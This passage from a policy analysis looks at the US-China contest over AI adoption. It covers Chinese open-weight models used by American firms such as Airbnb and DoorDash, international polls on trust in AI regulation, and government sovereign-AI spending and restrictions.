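| Ministries | None, as they use an American cloud | ChatGPT | 0 | 55 | 20 |

The country looks 100% American when measured by chips or by money paid to model developers, but 90% Chinese by downloads and 40% Chinese by tokens. The bank matters most for dependence on China, but it accounts for only one download.

The Emirates are a real case of this kind, since their largest AI data centers depend on American chips while K2-Think builds on Qwen.

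The United States has already won the hypothetical country by share of compute, one of David Sacks's measures, but the contest is close by Sriram Krishnan's count of tokens. Chips matter more than tokens to the argument for a coalition lead, because Washington can still refuse to sell the country more of them.

### Chinese models in American companies

The same split has appeared inside the United States. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months looking at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

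Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, which is one reason spending figures can't show how common such models are.

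The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, though they concede that much of this use is hard to track. Three companies are too few to show how common it is, but they are evidence that large American firms with plenty of alternatives choose Chinese models for routine work. The chairmen accept the companies' reasons and believe that no American open-weight model offers the same performance at the same price.

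The chairmen compare this with the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. The comparison is fair in that replacing a model also takes work. DoorDash told the committees it might need six months to replace one that is part of a larger system. But Beijing can't switch off a model that runs on DoorDash's own servers. The greater risks are hidden flaws in the model and dependence on future versions. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

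Some Chinese researchers hope for the same kind of lock-in as American officials do. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". So far the strategy has won China users but little income. When Airbnb runs Qwen for free, Alibaba earns no money to spend on a better model, but more engineers get to know its products.

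The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported in September.

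### Whom people trust

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results for 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. Across countries, the median share with at least some trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

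The table shows the share of respondents in ten of the countries who have a lot of trust or some trust. The United States has mutual defense treaties with only the first five.

| Country | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 21% | 17% | 47% |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% | 43% |
| South Korea | 58% | 21% | 53% |
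| India | 64% | 27% | 44% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| Kenya | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| South Africa | 50% | 57% | 42% |

People in most of these allied countries trust the United States less than people in the non-aligned ones do. But people in the three African countries trust China about as much as the United States, so that trust gives American sellers no particular advantage. India is the exception, with high trust in the United States and low trust in China.

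Pew asked about regulation, so its results don't show whose products people would buy. Someone might like ChatGPT and still doubt that Washington will regulate it properly. The interviews ended in April 2025, before the Action Plan, the exports program and the model cut-off, so none of these can explain the results.

General opinion of the United States has since worsened. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. People viewed the United States more favorably than China in only six of those countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. In Canada, favorable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33%, while those of China rose from 14% to 44%. The survey was not about AI, but Poushter and colleagues found that people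 who like a country are more likely to trust it to regulate AI.

A June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries directly about the AI race. The countries included American allies as well as India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that a clear majority in 11 countries thought China was ahead in AI capability and innovation. "Clear majority" seems too strong, since the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France only as at least 40%. In Germany, just 23% put the United States ahead.

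Most measures of capability put China several months behind, so many of these people are probably wrong about the frontier. Their impression could still affect what they buy. But according to both accounts of the poll, Chinese AI does less well on trust, which may be why DeepSeek's share is so low in Europe.

### Use without trust

France ranked fifth in the world for AI use in late 2025, at 44%, yet only 21% of French adults trusted the United States to regulate AI, the lowest figure in Pew's survey. France has its own chatbot, made by the Paris company Mistral, but American products are far more popular there, as in most of Europe.

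Thirteen countries other than the United States appear both in Pew's survey and among the 30 countries with the highest AI use in Microsoft's data. Across these 13, the correlation between AI use and trust in American regulation is about −0.3. With so few countries, that is weak evidence of any relationship, and it doesn't suggest that distrust keeps people from using AI. The pattern might differ in poorer countries, which are mostly missing from the comparison.

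Distrust should affect public purchases and data center contracts before it affects chatbot use. People choose chatbots on price and quality and can switch the next day if something goes wrong, while a government deciding where to keep tax records for ten years has more reason to care about who might cut it off.

In 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed about 240 chief information officers and other technology leaders in Western Europe, and 61% said that geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. The sample was small and the answers describe intentions, and American companies have kept their lead in the European cloud market through earlier periods of similar concern. Comparable surveys of government officials are scarce, so government purchases are better evidence.

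### What governments have bought and banned

Some governments had begun to reduce their dependence on American suppliers before the cut-off in June 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services that meet its sovereignty standards. In January 2026 France told its civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 with a video service that the state had built. France's armed forces signed an agreement to use Mistral's models. These decisions commit budgets or change what officials may use, though the sums are small.

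South Korea has gone further in developing its own models. Its government proposed to spend about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) on AI in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and is running a contest to develop a national model. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the contest because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen, a Chinese model. South Korea's idea of sovereign AI therefore excludes Chinese components at least as firmly as American ones.

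The largest figure in this area is the €200 billion that the European Commission said in February 2025 it would "mobilise" for AI. It is closer to a statement than to spending, because the target depends mostly on private investors. The angry remarks about unplugged nations and digital colonies that followed the model cut-off are also statements, and there is little public sign so far that they have changed a major contract.

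Sovereign AI spending often benefits American companies. India's government approved a national AI program in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion. By late 2025, the program had gathered more than 38,000 chips, most of them from Nvidia, for local researchers and start-ups to rent. South Korea also plans to use Nvidia's chips. A government that trains its own model on Nvidia chips becomes less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on American export licences. The amounts are also modest, with South Korea's proposed AI budget equal to about 1% of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in 2026.

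AM 590 The Answer reports that Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's products on security grounds. But these restrictions usually target the company's app, and a model that a business has downloaded and renamed is much harder to find.

### How much is due to American export policy?

The AI exports program can have caused very little of this adoption, because most of the figures above describe 2025 or early 2026 and Commerce designated the first packages only in November 2026. Nvidia's dominance began even earlier, and 59.4% of working-age people in the Emirates were already using AI in the first half of 2025, before Trump signed the order that created the program.

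The products themselves often explain rapid growth in AI use. South Korea had the largest increase in the second half of 2025, from 25.9% to 30.7%, and Washington did not have to promote the American products used there. Microsoft attributes the increase to Korean government policy, a fashion for AI-generated cartoon portraits, and better Korean-language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-5 scored 100.

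Awkwardly for the administration, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads within days of the order, and their lead grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. This doesn't show that the program failed, because it had not invited packages by then. But the Action Plan's call for leading American open-weight models addresses the problem more directly than the program does, and GPT-OSS and Nemotron suggest that American companies can compete in such models when they choose to.

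American policy has had a clearer effect on chip sales in the Gulf, which could not go ahead without licences. Even there, the effect came from Commerce ceasing to withhold chips from buyers who already wanted them.

The effect of the June cut-off is harder to judge. Schulman and colleagues finished their interviews a month before it, and Pew's question about regulating AI dates from 2025. If Pew asks that question again, a fall in trust would be hard to attribute to the cut-off alone, because opinion of the United States was already falling for other reasons. Contract renewals at American cloud companies would be more informative, but many contracts run for several years.
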